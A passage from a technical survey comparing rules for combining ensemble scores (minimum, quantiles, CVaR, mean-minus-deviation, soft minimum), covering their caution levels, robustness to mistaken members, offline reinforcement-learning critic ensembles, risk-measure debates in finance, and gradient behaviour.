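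The soft minimum also converges, but sometimes very slowly. Its limit for normal scores is μ − kσ²/2, where k is now the sharpness parameter, so its caution approaches kσ/2 standard deviations. If kσ is 4, the limit is 2 standard deviations, but a five-member ensemble reaches only about 0.8 because the exponential average depends mainly on scores about 4 standard deviations below the mean, and fewer than one draw in 30,000 is that low. At ordinary ensemble sizes, a sharp soft minimum therefore becomes more cautious as members are added, much as the hard minimum does.

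### Converting one rule into another

For normal scores, every rule in the table above subtracts, on average, some multiple of σ from the mean, so each setting of one rule has a counterpart in the others. Similarly, Hou and colleagues derived a penalty on disagreement among five critics from an option-pricing formula with three risk parameters, and found that it reduces to a constant times the critics' standard deviation. Different parameter settings that give the same constant therefore produce the same penalty.

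The next table gives the settings whose large-ensemble limits match the expected minimum.

| Minimum of | Mean-minus-deviation, λ | Quantile | CVaR, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members | 0.56 | 29% | 65% |
| 5 members | 1.16 | 12% | 30% |
| 10 members | 1.54 | 6% | 15% |
| 100 members | 2.51 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 500 members | 3.04 | 0.12% | 0.31% |

In the table, the minimum of five is at the 12 per cent quantile, although its average position is the 17 per cent quantile. The figures differ because the normal distribution thins out towards its lower end, so when the minimum falls at a very low quantile, its score is much lower. Those cases pull the average score down to the 12 per cent quantile.

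The values in the λ column are multiples of the true σ. The measured standard deviation is too small on average, so a designer who uses it needs a larger λ, 1.38 instead of 1.16 for five members and 1.67 instead of 1.54 for ten. For two members, λ rises from 0.56 to exactly 1, which is consistent with the minimum of two members being equal to m − sd.

The conversion lets a designer choose the level of caution separately from the size of the ensemble. To get the caution of a hundred members from only five, the designer can subtract a larger multiple of the standard deviation. But that multiple is above 2, the upper threshold for five members, so the combined score would be lower than every member's own score.

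The rules also differ in how much the combined score varies from one ensemble to another. With five members, the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67σ, while mean-minus-deviation set to the same caution has 0.61σ. With a hundred members, the figures are 0.43σ and 0.20σ. The minimum discards the exact values of all but one score, which loses useful information when the scores really are normal. If they are not, their standard deviation may describe the tail poorly, and mean-minus-deviation can lose its advantage.

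### Correlated members

Members that share training data or an architecture make some of the same errors. Suppose every pair of scores has correlation ρ. We can write member i's score as

μ + √ρ·σ·z₀ + √(1 − ρ)·σ·zᵢ,

where z₀ is a standard normal error common to all members and each zᵢ is independent. The common part shifts every score equally, so it shifts the minimum by the same amount. Only the independent part creates differences between members, and the expected minimum is

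μ − c(N)·√(1 − ρ)·σ.

At a correlation of 0.5, the caution of five members drops from 1.16 to 0.82, and restoring it takes 13 members. At 0.9, even 500 members give 0.96, less than four independent members would give. The factor √(1 − ρ) also applies to the quantile rule, CVaR and mean-minus-deviation, because their caution depends only on differences between members.

Training more members of the same kind strengthens a minimum by raising c(N), which grows slowly, and it leaves the shared error in the combined score at any N. Making the members less alike strengthens it by raising √(1 − ρ). If this also replaces some of the shared error with independent error, it reduces the error that doesn't show up as disagreement between members.

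### Heavy tails

How fast caution grows under the minimum depends strongly on the lower tail of the scores. Suppose each score is μ + σ·(1 − w), where w has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The mean and standard deviation are still μ and σ, but low outliers are much more common. The largest of N draws of w averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, so caution equals this sum minus 1 and grows like ln N. If the distribution is reversed so that the long tail is on the high side, caution is 1 − 1/N, which never exceeds 1.

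| Distribution of scores | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail on the high side | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.04 |
| Exponential tail on the low side | 1.28 | 1.93 | 4.19 | 5.79 |
| Upper bound for any distribution | 1.33 | 2.06 | 7.02 | 15.79 |

The bound in the last row is (N − 1)/√(2N − 1), which *Maxmin Q-learning* states for independent draws from any continuous distribution with a finite variance. With five members, the bound is only 0.17 above the value for a normal distribution, so heavy tails can make the minimum only slightly more cautious than expected. With a hundred members, heavy tails can make it much more cautious, and the conversion table may be very inaccurate.

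Rules with a fixed fraction are steadier. With the exponential tail on the low side, the limit for the 20 per cent CVaR rises only from 1.40 to 1.61, while the 20 per cent quantile moves closer to the mean, from 0.84 to 0.61. Mean-minus-deviation stays at λ by construction, so it accounts for low outliers only through their effect on σ.

### Hundreds of critics in offline reinforcement learning

A striking use of large N came from offline reinforcement learning in 2021. Critics trained on recorded data can badly overrate actions that the data do not contain, and the agent cannot try these actions to correct the error. An and colleagues modified soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses the lower of two critics' predictions, by changing only the number of critics, from two to N. They called the result SAC-N.

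The deduction (the mean prediction minus the minimum) was larger for random actions, on which the critics' predictions varied more, than for recorded ones, and the gap widened as N grew. The formula c(N)·σ predicts this pattern when σ differs between the two groups.

SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper datasets, though five or fewer were enough on datasets that recorded another agent's whole training history. Averaged over 18 datasets, SAC-N scored 84.5, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), the previous leading method, and 16.2 for ordinary SAC with two critics.

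An and colleagues traced the demand for critics to a kind of correlation. Near a recorded action, a critic's predictions change with the action at some rate in each direction, which its gradient describes. If all the critics have similar gradients, there is a direction in which their predictions rise or fall together. Suppose that the two least similar gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, that the action has d dimensions, and that the critics agree on the recorded action itself. Then for normalised gradients, moving a distance t in the worst direction produces a variance between critics of at most

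t²·ε·(N − 1)/(N·d).

When ε is small, σ is close to zero in that direction, so multiplying it by 3.04 instead of 0.56 still gives almost no penalty, and the policy can drift towards unfamiliar actions there.

Their second algorithm, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a training term that penalises similar gradients. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks. For independent normal scores, going from 500 members to 50 lowers c(N) from 3.04 to 2.25, which a 35 per cent increase in σ offsets. EDAC averaged 85.2 over the 18 datasets, too close to SAC-N's average to show that it performs better overall. It did clearly better on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, where it scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

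Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, reduced the ensemble size by a similar amount without a diversity term. Their LB-SAC algorithm is SAC-N with training batches of 10,000 examples instead of 256 and a learning rate raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size. It needed at most 50 critics, compared with 500 for SAC-N. Across nine datasets, LB-SAC and EDAC both averaged 93.4, and SAC-N averaged 92.6.

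The explanation is again σ. During training, the critics' disagreement about recorded actions levels off, but their disagreement about random actions keeps growing for a long time. Larger batches speed up this growth. When Nikulin and colleagues gave SAC-N the same number of critics as LB-SAC and trained it for ten million steps instead of one million, it reached a ratio between the two kinds of disagreement similar to LB-SAC's. The caution of a minimum therefore depends on how long the members have trained as well as on how many there are.

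Some of the original scores have proved hard to reproduce. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists SAC-N at 40.8 on one Hopper dataset, where An and colleagues reported 100.3. Both papers report about 101.7 for EDAC on that dataset.

### Setting caution directly

Later methods often fix a modest number of critics and tune a separate penalty. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation when training the critics, and reduces the multiple for unfamiliar actions as training goes on. Its policy still maximises the minimum, however. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses ten critics throughout, with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 on most tasks and 0 on one group of mazes.

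The effect of a fixed coefficient may still depend on the number of critics, N. The printed formula in that paper takes the square root of the summed squared deviations and then divides it by N. The resulting penalty equals the standard deviation divided by √N, so with ten critics a coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 0.16 on the standard deviation. Anyone who copied the formula and added critics would make the agent less cautious.

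Once the penalty is separate, large ensembles seem to help little. In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses mean-minus-deviation, performance improved as critics were added, then levelled off at a modest number. In *Beyond Penalization* (2026), two critics did about as well as four. Each test covered only two tasks or datasets, and the second method has other protections against unfamiliar actions.

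How much caution an agent needs depends partly on how many candidate actions it compares. The highest of n independent normal errors averages c(n) standard deviations above zero, by the same calculation as for the minimum. GEM scores up to 1,024 candidate actions before choosing one, and c(1,024) is 3.25. If the candidates were equally good, a single critic with independent errors would overrate the chosen action by more than three standard deviations on average. Wang and colleagues rank the candidates by mean-minus-deviation plus a term for how common each action is in the data. They can adjust λ after training as the number of candidates changes, whereas a designer who relied on the minimum would have to train more critics to add caution.

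Upadhyay's UNIQ varies its caution from state to state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never estimates the value of actions missing from the dataset and has a setting, the expectile, that controls how optimistic its value estimates are. UNIQ trains a small ensemble of value estimates and measures their standard deviation in each state. On held-out data, it also measures how far each predicted value is from the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state. It then divides the standard deviation by a high quantile of these errors, chosen by split conformal prediction. Where the result is large, UNIQ lowers the expectile, which makes it more cautious.

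Upadhyay acknowledges that the calibration provides a common scale but no guarantee for any particular state. On nine datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC. It used about 250 megabytes of graphics memory, a tenth of Upadhyay's estimate for EDAC.

UNIQ's component tests suggest that no single penalty suits every task. With a fixed penalty of one standard deviation, the score was 77.4 on a Walker2d dataset but only 13.7 on a Hopper dataset. Removing the penalty raised the scores to 82.5 and 58.1, respectively. With an uncalibrated standard deviation, the Hopper score was 16.1, compared with 59.3 for the full system.

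Increasing the ensemble from three members to five lowered the Hopper score from 59.4 to 16.8, which Upadhyay attributes to greater measured disagreement. For normally distributed member scores, however, the measured standard deviation should rise by only about 16 per cent between those sizes, which seems too little to explain the drop. The tests also used only one random seed, and the main results list the full system at 101.6 on the same Hopper dataset, so the figures are a weak guide to the size of each effect.

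## What can a single mistaken member do?

A mistaken member can underrate a good option (a false alarm) or overrate a bad one. The consequences differ because an optimiser searches for high combined scores. It passes over options that a member underrates, so a false alarm usually means only a missed opportunity, but it moves towards options that members overrate.

### How many members must be wrong

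One measure of protection is how many members must be wrong before their errors can make the combined score arbitrarily low, or arbitrarily high, while the other members' scores stay accurate. Statisticians call the corresponding fraction of a sample the breakdown point.

| Rule | Members that can pull the result down without limit | Members that can push it up without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
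| Hard minimum | 1 | N |
| Quantile rule, k-th lowest score | k | N − k + 1 |
| CVaR, average of the w lowest scores | 1 | N − w + 1 |
| Soft minimum | 1 | N |
| Mean-minus-deviation | 1 | More than λ²N/(1 + λ²) |
| Mean-minus-variance | 1 | N |

If k − 1 members give absurdly low scores, the k-th lowest score still comes from an accurate member, but one more false alarm makes it absurdly low too. It takes N − k + 1 overrating members to make it too high. The two counts for the quantile rule, k and N − k + 1, add up to N + 1, so raising k by one protects against one more false alarm but one fewer overrating member. With five members, two false alarms or four overrating members can corrupt the second-lowest score, while the median takes three of either.

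For mean-minus-deviation, suppose all N scores start equal and j of them rise by d. The mean rises by j·d/N and the standard deviation becomes (d/N)·√(j(N − j)). The combined score rises only if √j is greater than λ·√(N − j), which gives the condition in the table. At λ = 1, more than half of the members have to overrate the option.

Every rule except the quantile rule has a 1 in the middle column, but the damage per point of error varies. If five members' scores agree and one then falls, each point of the fall lowers the mean by 0.2 points, CVaR for the worst 40 per cent by 0.5, mean-minus-deviation with λ = 1 by 0.6, and the hard minimum by 1. Under mean-minus-variance with λ = 1, the damage grows with the square of the error, and a 10-point fall lowers the result by 18 points.

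Taking the minimum score rejects more good options than taking the second-lowest, but accepts fewer bad ones. Suppose that each of five members gives pass-or-fail judgements, independently rejecting 5 per cent of good options and accepting 5 per cent of bad ones. The minimum rejects an option if any member does, so it loses 23 per cent of the good options. The second-lowest score rejects an option only if at least two members do, so it loses 2.3 per cent. A bad option passes under the minimum about once in 3.2 million cases, because all five members must accept it, and under the second-lowest score about once in 33,000. A search through 100,000 bad options would therefore find about three that pass under the second-lowest score, but would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding one that passes under the minimum. If the members' errors are correlated, bad options pass far more often under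 both rules.

The minimum's N in the table is also less reassuring when only one member can detect a given flaw. Suppose option B, with scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, is dangerous, and the fifth member mistakenly scores it 8. The minimum rises from 0 to 7, which is a bounded change but enough to make B look better than A. In an ensemble that measures distinct requirements, the helpfulness scores cannot correct a mistaken harmlessness score, so a single overrating member can hide a defect completely.

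### When a higher score lowers the result

An aggregation rule respects unanimity if it never ranks option A below option B when every member scores A at least as high as B. In finance, this condition is called monotonicity. Mean-minus-deviation can violate it.

Suppose that all N scores are equal and one of them rises by d. The mean rises by d/N. The raised score is now d·(N − 1)/N above the mean and the others are d/N below it, so the standard deviation is (d/N)·√(N − 1). The combined score changes by

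(d/N) · (1 − λ·√(N − 1)),

which is negative once λ exceeds 1/√(N − 1).

Option A has five 5s, and C has four 5s and a 15, so no member scores A higher than C. With λ = 1, the formula gives 2 · (1 − 2) = −2, so C's combined score is 3 and A's is 5. An optimiser could raise C's combined score to 5 by changing the option so that the fifth member's score drops by 10 points and the other scores stay the same.

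The threshold for λ is 0.5 for five members, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. If a designer keeps λ fixed while adding members, the level of caution stays nearly constant, but the penalty for a lone high score becomes more likely to exceed what that score adds to the mean.

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, compares a certain loss of 4 with a risky loss that never exceeds 4 and has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √3. If an insurer charges the mean plus α standard deviations, α = √3 gives a premium of 6 for the risky loss but only 4 for the certain one. The risky loss's premium stays at or below 4 only if α is at most 1/√3, which is the threshold above with N = 4. The book presents this as the condition for the premium rule to be coherent, but that figure is specific to this example. Han and colleagues note that mean-deviation rules are not monotone in general,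 and with enough equally likely outcomes any positive coefficient violates monotonicity.

C is at least as good as A whichever member is right, so C's low score is defensible only if all the members may be wrong together. In that case, the lone 15 could be a sign that the members' predictions for C are unreliable.

### Penalising only shortfalls

The one-sided deviation mentioned earlier repairs the defect. It replaces the standard deviation with the semideviation, the square root of

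(max(0, m − s1)² + … + max(0, m − sN)²)/N,

so scores above the mean contribute nothing to the penalty directly. They still matter indirectly, because a high score raises the mean and so leaves the other members further below it. If one of N equal scores rises by d, the combined score now changes by (d/N) · (1 − λ·√((N − 1)/N)), which is positive for every λ up to 1. For option C at λ = 1 the change is a gain of 0.21 points instead of a loss of 2.

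The same limit works for any set of scores. Let h be the average shortfall, counting zero for members above the mean, and let S be the semideviation. When a member above the mean raises its score by a small amount e, the mean rises by e/N and the semideviation by (e/N)·(h/S). An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so h/S is at most 1, and with λ ≤ 1 the penalty cannot grow faster than the mean. When a member below the mean raises its score by the same amount, the objective increases by more because that member's own shortfall shrinks.

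*On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* proves a broader result with the same bound of 1 on the coefficient. Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions, so for an ensemble the guarantee holds even when the higher scores come from different members. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) extends monotonicity to a wider family of shortfall penalties, also with a limit on the coefficient. According to *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015), adding a deviation penalty to a coherent measure gives another coherent measure exactly when the result is never worse than the worst outcome. Therefore, if a rule gives a combined score below every member's score, it can also violate unanimity.

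The repair limits how cautious the rule can be. In a large ensemble with symmetrically distributed scores, the semideviation is 1/√2 times the standard deviation, so with λ at 1 or less, the rule's result can be at most 0.71 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum of five normal scores is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Designers who want that much caution from a rule that respects unanimity need the minimum, CVaR or the soft minimum.

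For the variance version, the repair is the cap on high scores described earlier, which *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) presents as setting aside a surplus. For option C at λ = 1, the cap is 5.625, which removes most of the fifth member's 10-point lead.

### A test with corrupted labels

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) measured how much influence an unreliable member gains under the hard and soft minimum. The method trains language models on medical questions. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on 5 to 17 criteria, and each criterion acts as one member. The method standardises each criterion's marks across 16 answers to the same question, then combines them across criteria.

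They chose a criterion that was consistently the weakest in ordinary training runs and corrupted its marks. They flipped 25 per cent of the marks at random in one condition and 50 per cent in another. In a third, they turned 25 per cent of passes into failures to imitate a harsh judge. They then recorded the criterion's weight, which is how strongly the combined score responds to it, as a multiple of an equal share.

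| Condition | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Random flips, 25% | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Random flips, 50% | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Harsh judge, 25% | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Flipping half of the marks makes them random, so under the hard minimum a criterion with no information had about twice an equal share of influence. With five criteria, that would be 42 per cent of the total weight. Standardisation probably contributes to the rise in influence. If all 16 answers fail a criterion, each gets a standardised score of 0 and the criterion rarely supplies the lowest score, whereas random marks create large differences between the answers' scores.

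The extra weight did no measurable damage. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, corruption changed the scores by between −0.007 and +0.008, for models whose best scores were around 0.18. Montero and colleagues did five training runs per condition, all with a 3-billion-parameter model. They interpret the result as no detectable degradation at this sample size, not as proof that there was none.

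This kind of corruption could also be expected to do little harm because the errors were independent from one answer to the next, so the model could not earn undeserved passes by changing how it answered. The test does not cover judges with errors the optimiser could exploit, such as one that mistakenly rewards long answers. It also does not show that the soft minimum distinguishes a bad criterion from a difficult one. The soft minimum gave the corrupted criterion less weight because its sharpness k rose only from 0.5 to 2 during training, which keeps the rule fairly close to the mean. A much sharper soft minimum would behave like the hard one.

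If designers know that a criterion is less important, they can shrink its standardised scores towards zero. Multiplying them by 0.2 reduced the criterion's weight to 0.83 of an equal share under the soft minimum and 0.30 under the hard minimum. Multiplying the raw marks instead has no effect, because standardisation cancels the factor.

### The case for ignoring extreme scores

Finance researchers have debated the same trade-off between value at risk (the quantile rule) and expected shortfall (CVaR). Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio. At the 99 per cent level, value at risk was $8.887 million and expected shortfall was $9.291 million. They then added one more loss and varied its size. Expected shortfall averages about ten losses here, so every extra million dollars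 in the added loss raised it by roughly $0.1 million, without limit. Value at risk stopped changing once the added loss was beyond the quantile.

Fitting a normal distribution first, an approach similar to mean-minus-deviation, makes the effect of one added observation grow with the square of its size in a large sample. A sufficiently extreme loss therefore matters more than it would without the fitted distribution. But over the range of losses that Cont and colleagues plotted, expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level was much more sensitive when they calculated it directly from the scenarios.

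They also prove that a risk measure that applies fixed weights to ranked outcomes cannot both be robust and always reward diversification. It always rewards diversification only if it gives the worst outcomes at least as much weight as the others, but it is robust to arbitrary small changes in the data only if it gives the most extreme outcomes no weight.

With a concave rule, if lowering one member's score reduces the combined score at all, lowering it further must reduce the combined score at least as fast. Under any concave rule that responds to a member's score, a false alarm from that member can therefore pull the combined score down without limit.

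As a compromise, Cont and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of quantiles that leaves out the most extreme ones. An ensemble could average its second- and third-lowest scores. This gives option B a score of 7.5, and it takes two false alarms to break. The compromise is not concave. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, prefer the median of the worst outcomes, which is a more extreme quantile.

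Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, object to treating extreme losses as outliers. Very large losses do happen in finance and insurance, and insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. Economists introduced expected shortfall because value at risk does not respond to the size of such losses. Emmer and colleagues therefore prefer to test how a measure responds to small errors throughout the data, a test that expected shortfall passes. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, also reject the classical definition of robustness for this purpose and propose an index of how robust each measure is, instead of classifying measures only as robust or not robust.

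The objection applies only partly to ensembles because a low score from a reward model, unlike a recorded loss, is a prediction and may be wrong. A low score is more like a recorded loss when the members accurately measure distinct requirements.

Kou and Peng also argue that expected shortfall can fail to reflect extreme losses. In their example, a possible loss grows while its probability shrinks in proportion, so the average of the worst outcomes stays the same. This can't happen with a fixed number of equally weighted members, because no member's share can fall below 1/N. If CVaR averages the two lowest scores, each further point the lowest score drops lowers CVaR by half a point.

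### What changes when someone optimises

These comparisons apply different risk measures to the same portfolio. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that investors choose their portfolios with the risk measure in mind, so the measure affects which portfolios exist. They study an investor who has to raise a fixed sum by accepting obligations to pay in different market conditions, and who picks the obligations that minimise the measured risk under the best available model. They ask whether the measured risk stays nearly the same if the true model differs slightly from that one.

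For value at risk at level p, the answer is generally no. If losses have no upper limit, the investor can make the measured risk as low as they like by promising enormous payments in the worst 1 − p of cases, which the measure ignores, and collecting the proceeds in all the others. If losses do have an upper limit, the best position takes the maximum loss in a set of cases whose total probability is exactly 1 − p. If the investor has even slightly underestimated that probability, the value at risk jumps to the maximum loss.

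Expected shortfall leads to robust solutions in the same three problems, under mild conditions on prices. The optimal positions can look similar, with a large loss in a few cases, but expected shortfall already accounts for the size of that loss. However, Embrechts and colleagues note that minimising expected shortfall can be as problematic as minimising value at risk if the range of possible models includes rare losses so large that the average may be infinite.

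They also tried a stronger form of caution, minimising the worst value at risk over all models close to the preferred one. In the problem they could solve, this moved the jump a short distance away from the quantile, so small errors no longer changed the result abruptly. The optimal position still had a small probability of a large loss.

An ensemble of requirements shows the same behaviour. Suppose a team has 35 units of effort to spend on a product with five requirements. A point on safety takes 3 units and a point on any of the others takes 1. Under the minimum, the best plan is 5 points on everything. Under the second-lowest score, the best plan is to spend nothing on safety and get 8.75 points on each of the other four, for a combined score of 8.75. The safety member's score of 0 is correct but doesn't affect the combined score. If one of the other scores also turns out to be 0, the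 combined score falls from 8.75 to 0.

CVaR for the worst 40 per cent is the average of the two lowest of the five scores. Giving up one point of safety frees enough effort to raise each of the other four scores by 0.75 points, but it lowers that average by 0.125, so the team keeps all five scores at 5.

But if safety cost more than 4 units a point, giving up a point would raise the other scores by more than a point, and zero safety would be best under CVaR too. At a cost of exactly 4, safety accounts for half the cost of adding one point to every score, and half is also the most weight CVaR can put on a single member. Only the hard minimum keeps the balanced plan however much safety costs. Embrechts and colleagues give a matching condition on prices for their problem without loss limits.

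### When the ignored member is right

The members may also be estimating the same quantity. Suppose five models predict the benefit of a drug at doses t from 0 to 10. Four learned from similar data and predict 5 + t. The fifth also learned from records of a side effect and correctly predicts 5 − 3t.

At a dose of 1, the scores are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2. The gap of 4 points might be ordinary noise, and a designer could reasonably use the second-lowest score to prevent one erratic model from determining the combined score. But the second-lowest score at dose t is 5 + t, so the optimiser selects the highest dose. At that dose, the combined score is 15, the true benefit is −25 and the gap between the models is 40 points.

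The mean, 5 + 0.2t, also fails because it is highest at a dose of 10. CVaR for the worst 40 per cent equals 5 − t, mean-minus-deviation with λ = 1 equals 5 − 1.4t, and the minimum equals 5 − 3t. All three are highest at a dose of 0, which keeps the true benefit at 5.

If the other four models are right instead, those three rules give up 10 points of benefit compared with the highest dose. The highest dose loses 30 points if the fifth model is right, so it is better on average only if that model's chance of being right is below one in four.

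## Can the combined score be optimised by gradients?

Gradient methods improve an option in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. An aggregation rule with kinks or jumps can disrupt these methods, but only if finding that direction requires differentiating the rule.

### Where the gradient passes

Policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, does not differentiate the rule. The optimiser samples responses y from the policy π, gives each a combined score R(y), and uses the identity

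∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. It differentiates only the log-probability of each response, and R(y) enters as a plain number. When Montero and colleagues trained language models with the soft minimum, for example, no gradient had to flow back through the judge model that marked the answers. Best-of-n sampling uses no gradients at all.

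A rule can still do indirect harm by giving many responses the same score. Suppose a judge marks ten criteria 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The hard minimum is 0 whether a response fails one criterion or nine, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. The soft minimum with k = 1 is 0.84 for one failure and 0.07 for nine.

Treating the score as a plain number also discards information about which changes would raise it. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) set up eight tasks in which an algorithm must improve a design, such as a DNA sequence or a robot's body, using only recorded examples. They note that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, can handle non-smooth objectives, but it scored lower on seven of the eight tasks than plain gradient ascent, which differentiates a learned scorer with respect to the design.

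Ascent of that kind does need the rule's derivative if the scorer is an ensemble, and so does actor-critic control. An and colleagues' SAC-N, for example, uses up to 500 critics. Its policy network outputs an action, and training adjusts the network in the direction that raises the lowest of the critics' predictions for that action.

The aggregation rule's derivative can matter even when nobody differentiates the scorers. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) calculates the policy's average return under each of N possible reward functions, then optimises a mixture of the mean and the CVaR of these N averages. Each average has an ordinary policy gradient, and the rule's derivative determines how much weight each gradient gets.

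### Each rule's gradient

Every rule's gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, w1·∇s1 + … + wN·∇sN, with weights that add up to 1.

| Rule | Weight on member i's gradient |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1/N |
| Hard minimum | 1 for the lowest-scoring member, 0 for the others |
| Quantile rule | 1 for the k-th lowest, 0 for the others |
| CVaR, average of the w lowest | 1/w for each of the w lowest, 0 for the others |
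| Mean-minus-deviation | (1/N) · (1 − λ·(si − m)/sd) |
| Mean-minus-variance | (1/N) · (1 − 2λ·(si − m)) |
| Soft minimum | exp(−k·si) divided by the sum of exp(−k·sj) over all members |

Except under the quantile rule, these are the weights the imagined adversary chooses. A small change in the option also changes the adversary's best weights slightly, but the change in weights has no first-order effect on the combined score because the weights were already optimal. Some versions of the quantile rule interpolate between neighbouring ranks, as the median does for an even number of members, so they split the weight between two members.

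The gradient of mean-minus-deviation involves dividing by the standard deviation, so it is undefined when all members agree. The objective has a kink there, like the one −|x| has at zero. Programmers usually add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Mean-minus-variance has no kink, and its gradient equals that of the mean when the members agree. Both rules can give high-scoring members negative weights in the gradient.

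For example, suppose option B has scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0 when a single setting x is 0. Raising x by one unit adds 1 point to each of the first four members' scores and takes 2 points off the fifth's. The slope of the combined score is the weighted sum of these rates. A gradient step with a step size of 0.1 changes x by 0.1 times the slope.

| Rule | Slope | Change in x | Fifth member's new score |
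|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Quantile rule, second-lowest score | 1 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | −0.78 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | −1.99 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hard minimum | −2 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean-minus-variance, λ = 1 | −7.28 | −0.73 | 1.46 |

The mean and the second-lowest score move B away from what the dissenter favours, and the other rules move B towards it. Mean-minus-variance produces by far the longest step because its weights grow with the disagreement.

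Large weights also magnify errors in the members' gradients. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent on a learned convex function can succeed if the learned gradients are accurate along the optimiser's path, even if they are poor elsewhere. After T steps, the result is within (G + ζ)·D/√T + ζ·D of the best possible value, where ζ is the largest gradient error on the path, G bounds the length of the true gradient and D is the width of the search region. The second term does not shrink with more steps. If every member's gradient has an error of at most e and all the weights are non-negative, the combined gradient's error is also at most e. For option B, the absolute values of the mean-minus-variance weights add up to 4.5, so the combined error can reach 4.5e.

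### Why a minimum ends at a tie

Where one member's score is strictly the lowest, the hard minimum behaves exactly like that score, so the optimiser can raise it unless that member is at its own peak. But at that peak another member often has the lowest score, so the minimum is usually highest where the lowest scores are tied.

In the example, lowering x raises the fifth member's score and lowers the fourth's until both are 4.67 at x = −2.33, which is the highest attainable minimum. But with a step size of 0.1, the optimiser never settles there. Each step lowers x by 0.2 when the fifth member's score is lowest and raises it by 0.1 when the fourth's is lowest. From the twelfth step onwards, x cycles through −2.4, −2.3 and −2.5, with minimum scores of 4.6, 4.6 and 4.5.

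With more settings, the path zigzags across a ridge on which two members tie. Each step mostly corrects the previous one and makes little progress along the ridge. Smaller steps reduce the loss but slow the optimiser down. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the mirror-image problem of minimising the largest of several losses. It cites the standard result that such methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the optimum of a non-smooth convex function, compared with 1/ε for a smooth one. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100, apart from constant factors. These guarantees assume convex losses, so they do not apply to neural network scorers.

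Actor-critic training is probably less prone to zigzagging than the example suggests. Each update averages over a batch of many situations, in which different critics are lowest, so a change of lowest critic in one situation alters only a small part of the total gradient. Ties are a bigger problem in gradient-based design, where each design follows its own path.

CVaR has kinks too, where a member enters or leaves the worst group. In the example, the combined score under CVaR for the worst 40 per cent reaches its maximum of 4.83 at x = −2.67, where the fifth member ties with the two members that began at 8.

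### Ways to settle at a tie

At any peak of the minimum, the tied members' gradients cancel under some set of non-negative weights. An optimiser can find these weights by finding the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients. Here the fourth and fifth members' slopes are 1 and −2, so the weights are 2/3 on the fourth and 1/3 on the fifth. A plain average of the two slopes is −0.5, which would move the optimiser off the peak.

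The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) performs this calculation with all the members, whether or not they tie. Each step maximises the gain of whichever member gains least. Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tried it on ensembles because the gradient of the minimum has poor convergence guarantees and tends to oscillate. MGDA is guaranteed only to reach a point where no small change benefits every member, and that point need not be the one with the highest minimum. In the example, it would not move from option B, because any change in x lowers some member's score.

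Kolli also tried conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which searches for a similar compromise but only among steps close to the one the mean would take. With its closeness parameter at 0.5, CAGrad would change B in the same direction as the mean but half as far, so the dissenter's score would still fall.

Another approach adds an auxiliary variable c. To maximise the minimum, maximise c subject to c ≤ si for every member. If the scores are linear, a standard linear-programming solver finds the tie directly. For CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's form is the target-score formula described earlier,

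c − (1/(αN)) · (max(0, c − s1) + … + max(0, c − sN)),

which the optimiser maximises over c and the option together. It removes the need to sort the scores, and because it is an average over members, a random subset of them gives an unbiased gradient for any fixed c. The kinks remain where a score equals c.

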